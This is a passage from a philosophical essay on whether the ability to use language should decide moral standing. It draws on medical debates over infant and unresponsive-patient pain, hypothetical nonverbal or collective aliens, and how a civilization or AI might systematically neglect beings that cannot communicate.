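But Meijer can hold that language matters for participation while standing depends on something else. A trustee who decides what is good for cows without attending to how they call, gather and refuse to move will probably make mistakes, and Steiner's argument alone does little to prevent them. Read this way, her proposal improves how people find out what animals want, and it does not imply that they can ignore an animal that makes no signals. An injured fish that hides its weakness from predators gives its trustee little evidence, but its injury may hurt as much as one that makes a dog howl.

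## What happened when medicine relied on speech as evidence of pain?

Doctors usually find out whether someone is in pain by asking. With a newborn, or an adult who cannot speak or move after a brain injury, they have to judge without the patient's own account, as Scanlon's trustee would for a piglet. Medicine has the fullest record of what happens when people treat speech as the standard evidence of a feeling. Specialists have argued in print over how to word their definition of pain, and at least one patient who could not speak later recovered and told her doctors what their test had missed.

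### The phrase "described in terms of such damage"

In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), an organization of researchers and clinicians, defined pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue ...". The World Health Organization and many other bodies adopted the definition.

The association added the last phrase to protect patients. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reprints the accompanying note. Many people report pain although doctors can find no injury. Under the note, doctors were to accept such an experience as pain if the patient reported it in the same way as pain from an injury. The official definition therefore covered a woman who reported constant back pain but had a normal scan.

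This did not help patients who could not report their pain. In 1996 the pediatrician Kanwaljeet Anand and the psychologist Kenneth Craig objected that the definition of pain does not apply to living things incapable of self-report. They listed newborns, small children, people in a coma or with dementia, and all nonhuman animals. In 2017 Anand added that the definition had made self-report the "gold standard" of evidence by default.

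In *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, the philosopher Murat Aydede replied that these critics had misread an "or" as an "and". A newborn with a surgical wound has an unpleasant experience associated with tissue damage, so she meets the first half of the definition and doesn't need to meet the second. He thought the note had misled people in a similar way, because "if they report it as pain, accept it" does not imply "if they don't report it, don't accept it".

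Aydede is right about the logic. A harder case for him is a woman with advanced dementia and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain without visible injury. She has no tissue damage and can't describe anything, so on a literal reading she meets neither half of the definition. Aydede answers that "described" meant "describable" and was intended as a stand-in for how the experience feels. On that reading she qualifies, because her experience is like the pain of an injury whether or not she ever mentions it. But few doctors would have found this meaning in the text, and the note contained no advice about patients who make no reports.

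### How the association changed the wording

In 2018 the IASP appointed a task force of 14 experts to review the definition. Most of them first wanted to replace "described in terms of such damage" with "perceived as such damage". Aydede warned them in a letter that this might exclude the groups they were trying to include. Perceiving something as damage seems to require some idea of what damage is, and a baby with a burned hand can hurt without that idea. The new wording would have set a requirement like Davidson's, that a creature must have the concept of belief before it can believe anything.

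The task force then consulted Peter Singer, who brought in two other philosophers, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea. They replied in February 2019 that the 1979 definition mixed a claim about what pain is with a claim about how to tell whether someone is in pain (the constitutive and evidential claims described earlier). They proposed to define pain as a conscious experience that feels like the kind tissue damage typically causes and that the subject easily regards as undesirable. They also proposed a separate list of the signs of pain, including behavior and brain activity, with a statement that a verbal description is not the only kind of evidence.

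Their own definition may partly share this problem. If regarding an experience as undesirable requires making a judgment about it, a newborn might not meet that condition either. If it only requires minding the experience, the problem doesn't arise.

The task force took up the idea of resemblance and published a draft for comment in August 2019. It received 808 responses from 46 countries, and 41.7% of respondents were satisfied with the draft while 41.5% were dissatisfied. Many disliked the word "aversive", which had replaced "unpleasant", and thought the draft put too much weight on injury. The final version, which the IASP adopted in 2020, went back to "unpleasant" and defines pain as an experience "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage". A note adds that verbal description is one of several ways to express pain, and that "inability to communicate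 does not negate the possibility" that a person or an animal feels it.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner also criticize the new wording. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, they ask who decides whether an experience resembles the pain of an injury. They would rather tie pain to nociception, the body's signaling of harm, and have the clinician establish whether it is happening. That would suit a newborn with a wound, whose doctor has to judge from the outside anyway. But it would let a doctor overrule the woman with back pain, whom the 1979 phrase was meant to protect. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the doctor could still respect her distress as suffering. Their question is also about how to tell whether two experiences are alike, and the experiences can be alike even if nobody can compare them.

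### Surgery on newborns

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia. Doubts about infant pain are much older than the 1979 definition, so the definition cannot have started this practice. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces these doubts from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioral psychology and pediatrics.

In a 1987 review, Anand and Hickey listed doctors' traditional reasons for these doubts, none of which was simply that babies cannot talk. Early studies had concluded that newborns respond to painful stimuli without using the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Doctors also thought that newborns might not remember pain and so could not interpret it as adults do. Some argued that a high pain threshold would protect a baby during birth.

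Another argument was that newborns' nerves lack myelin, a fatty coating that speeds up signals. *Pain Relief in Neonates* points out that adults' pain signals also travel along nerve fibers with little or no myelin. Adults say they feel pain, so a lack of myelin cannot prevent it.

Many doctors also feared the drugs. According to *Anesthesia and the Developing Brain*, they kept anesthesia to a minimum because it might kill an infant by lowering its blood pressure or stopping its breathing. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, adds that many clinicians in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that newborns feel nothing. A surgeon who withheld an opiate for this reason may well have believed the baby would suffer, so the practice alone does not show what doctors thought about infant pain.

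Doubts about whether newborns feel pain probably lasted partly because newborns can't describe it. An adult who wakes during an operation can report it afterward, and one such report is enough to show a surgeon that the anesthetic failed. A newborn can only cry and struggle, and doctors who took those responses for reflexes didn't count them as evidence of pain.

Newborns having surgery often could not even struggle, because they were given muscle relaxants, which paralyze a patient without relieving pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report on newborns who had surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself soon after birth. Of these babies, 77% received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anesthetic. A paralyzed baby lies still whether or not it is in pain, so the drug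 took away movement as a sign of pain.

### The fentanyl trial of 1987

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green looked for signs of pain that paralysis could not hide. Sixteen premature babies were having the same operation on the ductus arteriosus. All received nitrous oxide and curare, which paralyses the muscles. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid.

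The eight babies without fentanyl had significantly larger changes in blood sugar and in adrenaline, noradrenaline and other stress hormones. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more of a substance that muscles release as they break down. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications and needed more ventilator support. Anand's group ran a second trial with 36 newborns having other kinds of surgery, and found that halothane, an anesthetic gas, also reduced the hormonal response.

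These results do not prove that newborns feel pain. Stress hormones might rise without the baby feeling anything, and fentanyl might lower them by damping a reflex. But doctors did not have to settle that question to change their practice, because the main practical argument for withholding opioids was that they were dangerous, and in this small trial the babies who received fentanyl did better.

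In the Bernard Becker Medical Library's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019), Anand recalls being surprised that babies had three times the stress response of adults. His colleagues were lukewarm about the research. Newspapers then attacked "disgraceful doctors" for operating on babies without anesthesia, and later printed apologies. Even after that, according to *New techniques, new challenges*, clinicians were slow to accept the findings.

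### Patients who follow commands without moving

After a severe brain injury, some people wake from a coma but show no sign of awareness. They open their eyes, sleep and yawn, but do not respond when someone speaks to them. Doctors call this a vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. In 1994 a task force of several medical societies stated that patients who remain in this state are "unaware and insensate" and cannot be conscious of pain.

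Twelve years later, Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. The two requests produced different patterns of brain activity, both similar to those of healthy volunteers. She could not move on request, but she apparently understood the instructions and followed them.

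In a later study of 54 patients, five could perform these tasks. *Consensus on covert awareness* reports that one of them used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, reports results from 353 adults at six centers in several countries. Staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. The patients then received instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both.

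| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Followed commands on MRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, without visible command-following | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, with visible command-following or intelligible speech | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The commonly quoted figure of 25% comes from the first two rows, in which 60 of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands followed them covertly. But patients in the second row had already shown some awareness, for example by following an object with their eyes. Among patients diagnosed as unconscious, the proportion was one in five. The proportion may be different in ordinary hospitals, because these patients had reached specialist centers and many had survived for months. The rate varied from 2% at one center to 45% at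 another.

In the bottom half of the table, only 38% of the patients who visibly responded to commands at the bedside also passed on MRI or EEG, so the test often misses people who can follow commands. The task is tiring, since a patient has to remember the instruction and keep imagining for several minutes. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a woman in an earlier study who failed a scanner test but later recovered and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

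By the calculation in the first section, if a patient who understands commands has a 38% chance of passing, failing multiplies the odds that she understands by 0.62. If she had an even chance of understanding before the test, she would still have a 38% chance of understanding after failing it. This assumes that silent patients who understand pass as often as the visibly responsive ones did, and that nobody passes without understanding.

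Later work casts doubt on the second assumption. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published methods of finding command-following in EEG recordings. They tested these on recordings from hospital patients who had been given no commands, so every positive result was false. Seven methods gave a positive result for at most 7% of patients, but the other three did for 14% to 23%. On recordings from people in a coma after cardiac arrest, the same three methods gave positive results for 12% to 27%.

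Bodien and colleagues cite one of the three, from 2011, among the methods first tried on healthy volunteers. Some of their 60 patients may therefore be false positives, though nobody knows how many. The fault seems fixable. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected a statistical error in the 2011 method, it gave false positives for fewer than 1% of a new group of patients and still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement.

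Researchers are now trying to adapt such tests so that patients can communicate. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026), the neurologist Jan Claassen describes a study in which unresponsive intensive care patients used EEG to raise and lower the frequency of a beeping tone. He calls it "only a first step".

### A test that still needs language

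These tests no longer require patients to speak or move, but patients still have to understand instructions. A person who is awake and in pain will fail if her injury has destroyed her ability to understand speech, and so will any newborn or dog.

This kind of mistake already happens when clinicians assess consciousness. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* (Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier, 2025) cites a study of people with global aphasia, which severely damages both speech and understanding. These patients were fully conscious, but the standard bedside scale classified half of them as only minimally conscious. The scale includes instructions and questions that they could not follow.

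Other tests don't require patients to follow instructions. For example, doctors can measure how much glucose the brain uses while a patient rests, and Aubinet and colleagues report that this distinguishes vegetative from minimally conscious patients well. But researchers learned which patterns to look for by comparing patients already classified by behavioral scales, so these tests could repeat the scales' mistakes about people with aphasia.

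Understanding is also the wrong test for pain. A patient who can imagine playing tennis on request can very probably feel pain, but a patient who can't might feel it just as much. Some patients in a vegetative state grimace or cry, and many doctors regard this as a reflex, much as Descartes regarded the cries of animals. Hawkins argues that doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all these patients, regardless of their scan results. However, these drugs can also make patients drowsy and slow their rehabilitation.

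### Reading pain from faces and heartbeats

Nurses on newborn wards need to know whether a particular baby is in pain. In the early 1980s, some nurses asked the Canadian researcher Celeste Johnston for a way to measure that pain. National Geographic's *Why it's so hard to treat pain in infants* reports that in 1986 she was among the first to show that babies' heart rates and oxygen levels change during painful procedures.

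At about the same time, the psychologists Ruth Grunau and Kenneth Craig developed the Neonatal Facial Coding System. Observers using it record particular movements, such as a bulging brow or tightly squeezed eyes, rather than judging whether a baby looks in pain. Grunau recounts in *Personal perspectives* that many later scales adopted its main facial movements.

One of these is the Premature Infant Pain Profile, which combines several signs because each can have causes other than pain. A baby's heart may race from hunger, for instance. The observer gives up to three points each for three facial movements, a rise in heart rate and a fall in blood oxygen. The baby can get up to three more points for being very premature and three for being asleep, because such babies react less to the same injury. In the original version, a very premature baby sleeping peacefully could therefore score six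 points before anyone touched it. A 2014 revision fixed this by adding the extra points only if the baby shows some reaction.

Observers still miss pain. In Newswise's *Babies Feel Pain Even if They're Not Crying*, the neurobiologist Maria Fitzgerald says progress in treating infants' pain has been slow because there is no agreed and reliable way to assess what they feel. The sickest babies may need blood tests up to ten times a day, yet they are often too weak to react strongly. A baby with a breathing tube cannot cry aloud.

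Observers can also see pain where there may be none. Very premature babies pull a leg away from a light touch as well as from an injury. *Postnatal Temporal, Spatial and Modality Tuning of Nociceptive Cutaneous Flexion Reflexes* notes that before about 35 weeks of gestation, the cortex does not clearly distinguish touch from injury either. Unless a light touch hurts these babies, pulling away is poor evidence that they are in pain.

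What observers believe about a baby affects how they read signs of pain. *Parental judgements of infant pain* (Pillai Riddell, Badali and Craig, 2004) examined how parents' judgments depend on the mental abilities they attribute to the infant, as well as on its behavior and the situation. Doctors' beliefs may affect their judgments too. *The fetal pain paradox* points out that doctors accept certain responses as evidence of pain in a premature baby, but some dismiss the same responses as reflexes in a fetus of the same age.

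Researchers can check an adult pain scale against what patients say. With newborns, they have to extrapolate from older people, such as adults who have described having a breathing tube put in while awake, which one said felt like suffocating. Recording brain activity still depends on speech, because scientists learned which responses go with pain largely from people who could report it. Software may not remove this dependence either. *Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection* (Mustafa, Mohd Zain and colleagues, 2026) maps a growing field of research, but a program trained on nurses' scores will also reproduce their mistakes.

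Another check is to give a painkiller and see whether the score falls. If it does, the baby may be in less pain, or the drug may only have made it too drowsy to move its face.

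## Which alien beings would a language test miss?

Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so every alien in this debate is hypothetical, drawn from astronomers' estimates, philosophers' thought experiments, and a few novels. Without language, an alien's mind would be harder to judge than a newborn's or a dog's. A doctor who wonders whether a newborn is in pain can compare the baby with adults who talk, and a dog's nerves are much like ours because we share ancestors. An alien would have no relatives that can talk to us, so if it failed a language test, we might have little other evidence of whether it had a mind. Wilson and Cleland (2015), in *The moral subject of astrobiology*, point out that we have only one example of life to generalize from, and that people have modeled their idea of moral status on a single species.

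### What has to go right

An alien would pass a language test only if all of the following were true:

- It sends signals of some kind.
- It uses a channel that we watch. A radio telescope would not detect a species that communicates by scent.
- Its signals are neither too fast nor too slow for us to notice.
- We recognize the sender as a unit. We might mistake a colony's message for the noise of its members.
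- We can recover the meaning.
- It has a reason to address us.

If each condition had a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, only about 53% of alien minds would pass the test. If each chance were 50%, one in 64 would pass. By the silence calculation in the first section, failing would then be almost no evidence that a being lacks a mind.

Even a search limited to radio can miss a signal in many ways. Centauri Dreams' *Into the Cosmic Haystack* (2018) describes the astronomer Jill Tarter's picture of the search as a haystack with nine dimensions. There are three for space, two for polarization, and one each for time, frequency, sensitivity and modulation, which is the way a signal carries information. An astronomer could point a telescope at the right star, tune it to the right frequency and still find nothing because the signal stopped reaching Earth a year earlier.

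*A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien* (Brooks, Janin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that we might recognize a signal without understanding it. Male fireflies flash in patterns that differ from those of other species nearby, and they spend little time lit because flashes attract predators. The paper models an alien beacon with similar constraints. The beacon had to stand out from 158 pulsars, which are spinning remnants of stars that give off regular radio pulses, and stay off as much as possible to save energy. Without the energy constraint, the most distinctive beacon pulsed about 40 times a second and was on for about 36% of each cycle.

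Only two of the pulsars scored as well as this beacon, and both are probably natural, so a distinctive pattern does not prove there is a sender. The model also removes only one of the six conditions, because the aliens must still broadcast by radio and want someone to notice. By Brooks and colleagues' figures, matching the radio output of a bright pulsar would take about 25 billion times the power human civilization uses. A flash that means only "I am here" would also fail a test that requires conversation.

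### What the Drake equation counts

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation on a blackboard on November 1, 1961, at a conference he had organized, according to Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50*. It estimates N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy whose transmissions we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The fraction of those planets on which life appears is fl, and the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves is fi. The communication term, fc, is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology we could detect from space. L is how long they remain detectable.

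If intelligent species evolve on 1,000 planets and fc is 0.1, the equation leaves out 900 of those species, however much their members think and feel. The term fi has already excluded every planet whose animals can suffer but never become intelligent.

These omissions make sense for a search, because astronomers cannot detect a species that gives off no sign of itself, and N was never a count of the beings that matter morally. The chapter *Fraction of civilizations that develop a technology that releases detectable signs* (2015) explains that fc matters for evaluating searches because radio technology is "hardly inevitable". According to a Nautilus article on the odds of alien contact, Drake probably meant the equation to stimulate discussion and help evaluate proposed research.

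Brooks and colleagues note that Earth has become quieter at radio wavelengths as cable and the internet have replaced analog television. If Earth became too quiet to detect, it would no longer count toward N, but its inhabitants would matter just as much.

### Silent beings

A solitary species might never develop a language because its members would have nobody to talk to. Octopuses live mostly alone, yet they solve new problems. Their last common ancestor with us was a wormlike creature that lived about 600 million years ago. In Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), Singer quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that meeting an octopus is "probably the closest we will come to meeting an intelligent alien". An alien with the habits of an octopus and a much larger brain could plan, remember and suffer without ever developing a language.

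A language test might also miss beings that think too slowly. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines planet-sized aliens in which a signal takes hours to pass from one part of the mind to another. If each step took an hour instead of a millisecond, a reply that takes a person one second would take about six weeks. Someone who asked a question and waited an afternoon would get no answer. The being might not even notice the question, because it would be over too quickly.

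A language test could also miss beings that can talk but don't want to. Centauri Dreams describes the physicist Frank Wilczek's speculation that the most advanced machine intelligence would work best in cold, dark places and might want to be left alone. Other aliens might keep quiet because they fear whoever is listening. Brooks and colleagues point out that nearly all species on Earth have some signal that announces their presence, which is a reason to expect the same of life elsewhere. But animals mostly direct these signals at their own kind, so this is weak evidence that aliens would signal to other species.

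Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris* shows how hard it might be to tell these cases apart. An ocean that covers almost a whole planet builds huge structures and sends visitors to scientists, modeled on the scientists' memories. After generations of study, nobody knows whether the ocean is addressing the scientists, experimenting on them or doing something people have no word for.

### Beings that feel but have no language

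Some aliens might have feelings like an animal's but no language. Creatures under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, for example, might flee from heat and guard their wounds. They might even cry out, but Descartes' rule excludes cries because they only express passions. These creatures would fail the test even if we listened longer or built better telescopes, because there would be no language to detect.

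Nonverbal aliens could be far more common than talking ones. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel ask readers to suppose that each galaxy has, over its lifetime, a million planets where life reaches about the level of Earth's vertebrates, octopuses and some insects. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so it would have a quintillion such planets. If each galaxy produces only one technological civilization, planets with animal-level life outnumber civilizations by a million to one. If the supposed figure of a million is even roughly right, a language test would miss the great majority of planets where anyone can suffer.

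Singer asks his students whether scientists could have killed and dissected E.T., the friendly alien in Steven Spielberg's film, to learn from his body. They unanimously say no, which shows that they don't restrict moral standing to human beings. But E.T. learns some English and has feelings that the audience easily recognizes, so the students might not give the same answer about a silent alien. Singer recognizes that the example doesn't go far enough and extends it with the argument from species overlap.

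He also explains why it could be hard to tell whether an alien suffers. We attribute pain to other animals because their nerves and behavior resemble ours, and because our common ancestry makes it likely that similar parts work in similar ways. An alien would not share our ancestry and might not have similar nerves, so we might have only its behavior to judge by. That behavior could still be good evidence, as it is with octopuses, but we would have to interpret it without knowing how the alien acts when it is injured or hungry.

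### Collective beings

A colony or swarm as a whole might have a mind, with signals passing between its members much as they do between neurons in a brain. An observer could listen to the members and never suspect that there was a larger mind, or talk with the larger mind and forget that its members might have feelings too.

Vernor Vinge's *Zones of Thought* novels contain doglike aliens called Tines. In the Nautilus interview *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel explains that no single Tine shows sophisticated behavior, but a larger consciousness emerges when they form a pack. An explorer who tested a single Tine would get no sensible answer, though its pack could have given her one. If she then dealt only with packs, she might come to treat a wounded member as a damaged part.

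Schwitzgebel argues that group minds may exist outside fiction. He addresses materialists, who believe consciousness arises from matter organized in the right way, and uses two invented species to challenge their assumptions about what a conscious being must be like.

The first species, the "supersquids", are as intelligent and artistic as human beings. Each has a thousand tentacles, which contain most of its brain and exchange signals by light. It can detach its tentacles and send them across the sea while still thinking as one animal. Schwitzgebel concludes that a conscious being need not be in one piece.

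The other species, the "antheads", look like woolly mammoths and are excellent conversationalists, though they think ten times more slowly than people. Their heads and humps hold ten million insects instead of neurons. An anthead can love Shakespeare even though none of its insects knows who he was. A materialist who accepts that antheads are conscious must also accept that a conscious being can consist of smaller animals. Most materialists believe that rabbits are conscious, so a group would not need to be especially clever to be conscious.

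Schwitzgebel then considers the United States as a single thing made of people. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or about 100 trillion in total. The United States has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If only one three-hundredth of what stimulates those cells counts as information from other people, the country also has about 100 trillion connections. Schwitzgebel accepts that quantity alone is not enough, since a huge download is not conscious. But the country also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example by taking a census. He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, with experiences beyond those of its citizens.

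A language test would not clearly exclude the United States, because the country issues threats and describes itself in official statements. The test could therefore classify a country as conscious but not a rabbit.

### Objections to group consciousness

The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi both deny that one conscious being can be part of another. Putnam stipulated this to avoid having to say that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a whole. Tononi holds that when one information-integrating system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. Schwitzgebel answers with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. If tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and took over the work of your neurons, you would go on talking as before, but on Putnam's rule you would no longer be conscious. Tononi's rule seems to imply that in a complicated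 enough election, one extra ballot could make all the voters lose consciousness.

Other philosophers object to the comparison between a country and a brain:

- Andy Clark argues that consciousness requires very fast, synchronized activity. Schwitzgebel replies that this would rule out the planet-sized aliens for no reason except their slowness.
- Fred Dretske suggested that a country's states have meaning only because conscious people give it to them, just as people give meaning to the mercury in a thermometer. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the country, not outside users of it.
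- Daniel Dennett thought it unhelpful to call something so unlike a person conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that we can do so without assuming that a country's anger feels like ours.
- David Chalmers suggests, without endorsing the idea, that a country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the connections between them. A mammoth with two little people inside, talking to each other, would not be a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one part of its brain, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two.

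Chalmers's suggestion is the most damaging to the case that the United States is conscious, because individual people usually think up the cleverest things a country does. It has much less force against antheads, since no insect inside one can do anything like what the whole animal does. A person can therefore deny that countries are conscious and still accept that an alien hive might have a mind.

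François Kammerer developed a more careful version of Putnam's rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, a group is not conscious if it acts conscious only because some of its members have conscious thoughts about the group. This rules out consciousness in a country that depends on its citizens' ideas of it, but allows it in antheads, whose insects know nothing of the whole.

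Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies with the case of Leo, who manages the video feed from a deep-sea trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo has never heard of the group. On Wednesday, he is depressed and keeps working only because he knows the group would otherwise stop seeing the trench. He does exactly the same work on both days, yet Kammerer's principle seems to imply that the group stops seeing the trench on Wednesday. Kammerer could answer that the job doesn't strictly require Leo's thoughts, but Schwitzgebel argues that a very strict reading might leave the principle with no groups to exclude.

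If Kammerer is right, we could not decide whether an alien hive was conscious just by talking to it. We would also need to know whether its members think about the hive, and whether it could function if they didn't. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given a reason to believe in group minds or only challenged materialists to explain why there are none. He also leaves open whether a conscious group would have rights.

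### The Copernican argument

The argument that Schwitzgebel and Pober published in 2026 alongside their mimicry argument about machines does not depend on what a being is made of. They call a being behaviorally sophisticated if it can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways. These terms describe only what it does, so they don't assume that it is conscious. The argument runs as follows:

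1. At least a thousand behaviorally sophisticated species have evolved or will evolve in the observable universe.
2. Unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we are not specially privileged among them in being conscious.
3. If only we and a few others were conscious, we would be specially privileged.
4. Therefore we should assume that consciousness is not rare among these species.
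5. If some of them lacked consciousness, we would expect a striking difference between them and the others.
6. Therefore we should treat any behaviorally sophisticated being as conscious by default, unless we have a specific reason for doubt.

A thousand species would be only one per billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. These estimates are opinions, since nobody has observed an alien civilization. Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat* reports that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought humanlike intelligence must be extremely rare, because bacteria survive catastrophes so well without it. If we were the only behaviorally sophisticated species, we would have no others to resemble and the argument would fail.

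The second step adapts the principle from cosmology that we should not assume we are at the center of the universe. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel imagines a species that travels with a consciousness detector and tests one sophisticated species after another. If all of them failed, the travelers would be astonished when human beings passed. Schwitzgebel and Pober add that the principle applies only where we don't already know the answer. For example, we know that lumps of coal are not conscious, so we are certainly unusual in being conscious among things that contain carbon.

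One objection is that only a conscious being can find itself conscious. We would have made the same discovery about ourselves whether 2% or 100% of sophisticated species were conscious, so that discovery may not show which figure is closer to the truth. Schwitzgebel and Pober respond by defining an observer by its behavior, which keeps species without consciousness in the comparison. Someone who thinks an observer must be conscious will reject this definition, and for that person the argument is much weaker.

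The fifth step is needed because the fourth leaves room for many exceptions. Pober and Schwitzgebel say we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of sophisticated species were, but less so if 20% were. Under the fifth step, we should look for a reason before treating a particular species as an exception. An inability to learn flexibly might be such a reason, and so might the discovery that the aliens were solid wood inside. Evidence that a being was built to imitate conscious beings would also remove the default presumption that it is conscious.

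Schwitzgebel and Pober stress that behavioral sophistication is sufficient for this default but not necessary for consciousness. When Nautilus asked Schwitzgebel whether the standard could miss a lot of consciousness in the universe, he answered, "For sure." His example was jellyfish, which have neurons and might be conscious even though their behavior is not sophisticated.

### How far the argument extends

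Schwitzgebel and Pober end by extending the argument to life without language. They reason that we would be remarkably lucky to live on a planet with conscious nonlinguistic animals if similarly complex creatures almost everywhere else had no experiences. They conclude that we should assume alien life is conscious if it is about as complex or sophisticated as the animals we are justified in regarding as conscious on Earth.

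This helps nonverbal aliens most. If we are right to think that fish are conscious, we should assume the same of any equally complex swimmers on Europa, even if their bodies use a different chemistry. But someone who doubts that fish are conscious will also doubt that the swimmers are. The argument also concerns only consciousness, so we need a further reason to conclude that the swimmers can feel pleasure or pain.

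Whether a silent being passes the test depends on why it is silent. Aliens that talk among themselves and ignore us meet the original standard if we can observe them. A solitary alien does not, because it neither communicates nor cooperates in complex ways. The extension covers it, though, if its other behavior is as complex as an octopus's. A very slow being might qualify if someone recorded it for centuries and played the recording back at high speed. Until then, we would have no reason to compare it with an animal.

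Collective beings are the hardest to fit into the test. An anthead meets the original standard because that standard applies to anything that plans, communicates and cooperates, whatever its parts are. The case for a simpler hive being conscious would have to rest on a comparison with groups on Earth, such as bee colonies, and few people are confident that a colony has experiences of its own. The argument also leaves open whether the members of a conscious group are conscious. If an anthead could talk about Shakespeare, that would be good evidence that it has a mind, but we would have to study its insects to find out whether they can suffer.

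## Would an expanding civilization or AI systematically neglect beings that do not communicate?

A civilization that settled many worlds would make mistakes about which of them held moral patients. Its neglect would be systematic if it kept making mistakes about the same kind of being and nobody corrected them. Inspectors who were merely careless would overlook talkative and silent beings alike, and a second visit would catch some of those they missed.

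Suppose a civilization settles 1,000 worlds, 100 of which hold moral patients. On 10 of those 100, somebody sends signals the settlers can understand, and the settlers protect only those 10 worlds and miss the other 90. They should not be reassured by a world's silence, because about 9% of the silent worlds (90 of 990) hold moral patients, compared with 10% of all the worlds.

Repeat inspections would not help inspectors who only listened for speech, because they would find moral patients on the same 10 worlds every time. Careless inspectors with a one-in-ten chance of noticing moral patients on any visit would find them on about 65 worlds after visiting each of the 100 ten times.

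Suppose the settlers add three checks that do not rely on speech, and each catches 30% of the worlds that the speech rule misses. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three will miss a given world is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The settlers would find about 59 of the 90 worlds and miss 31. If all three checks tested for the same thing, such as a brain like a mammal's, they would catch the same 27 worlds, and the second and third checks would add nothing.

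An error like this might last for at least four reasons. Silent beings cannot complain, settlers may copy one rule everywhere, bargains leave out anyone who cannot bargain, and AI systems learn their values from people who can say what they want.

### Silent beings cannot complain

Organizations discover many of their mistakes because somebody complains. A settlement agency that counted complaints would receive none from either the 90 worlds it had wronged or the 900 worlds with nobody to wrong, and it might take the low total as proof that its policy worked.

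Doctors occasionally learn that a test for awareness missed an unresponsive patient, because a few patients recover and describe what happened. No member of a species without language could do this. Its members might still bite, flee or break equipment, but settlers could easily dismiss this behavior as a hazard of the planet.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret describes how uncertainty makes this neglect worse. Some agents would stop an activity if they knew it caused suffering, but continue when they are unsure. Human victims can usually tell them, but wild animals can't, and perhaps conscious computer programs couldn't either. Sentient Futures, which tests how AI systems reason about animals, likewise describes animal welfare as an area where other kinds of feedback are especially unlikely to correct a model's blind spots.

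### The Requerimiento

Spain's conquest of the Americas offers a precedent for counting silence against people. In 1513 the Spanish crown adopted the *Requerimiento*, a statement for its commanders to read aloud before attacking. It announced that the pope had granted the land to the Spanish monarchs and demanded that the listeners accept the authority of the Church and the crown. It warned that if they refused or delayed, the Spaniards would make war on them and enslave them, and that the resulting deaths would be their own fault.

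Commanders read the text in Spanish to people who did not know the language, and sometimes to empty villages. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas wrote that he did not know whether to laugh or weep at it. Listeners who did not understand the demand could not accept it, and the procedure treated their silence as refusal. Successive expeditions carried the same text, so this happened in many places.

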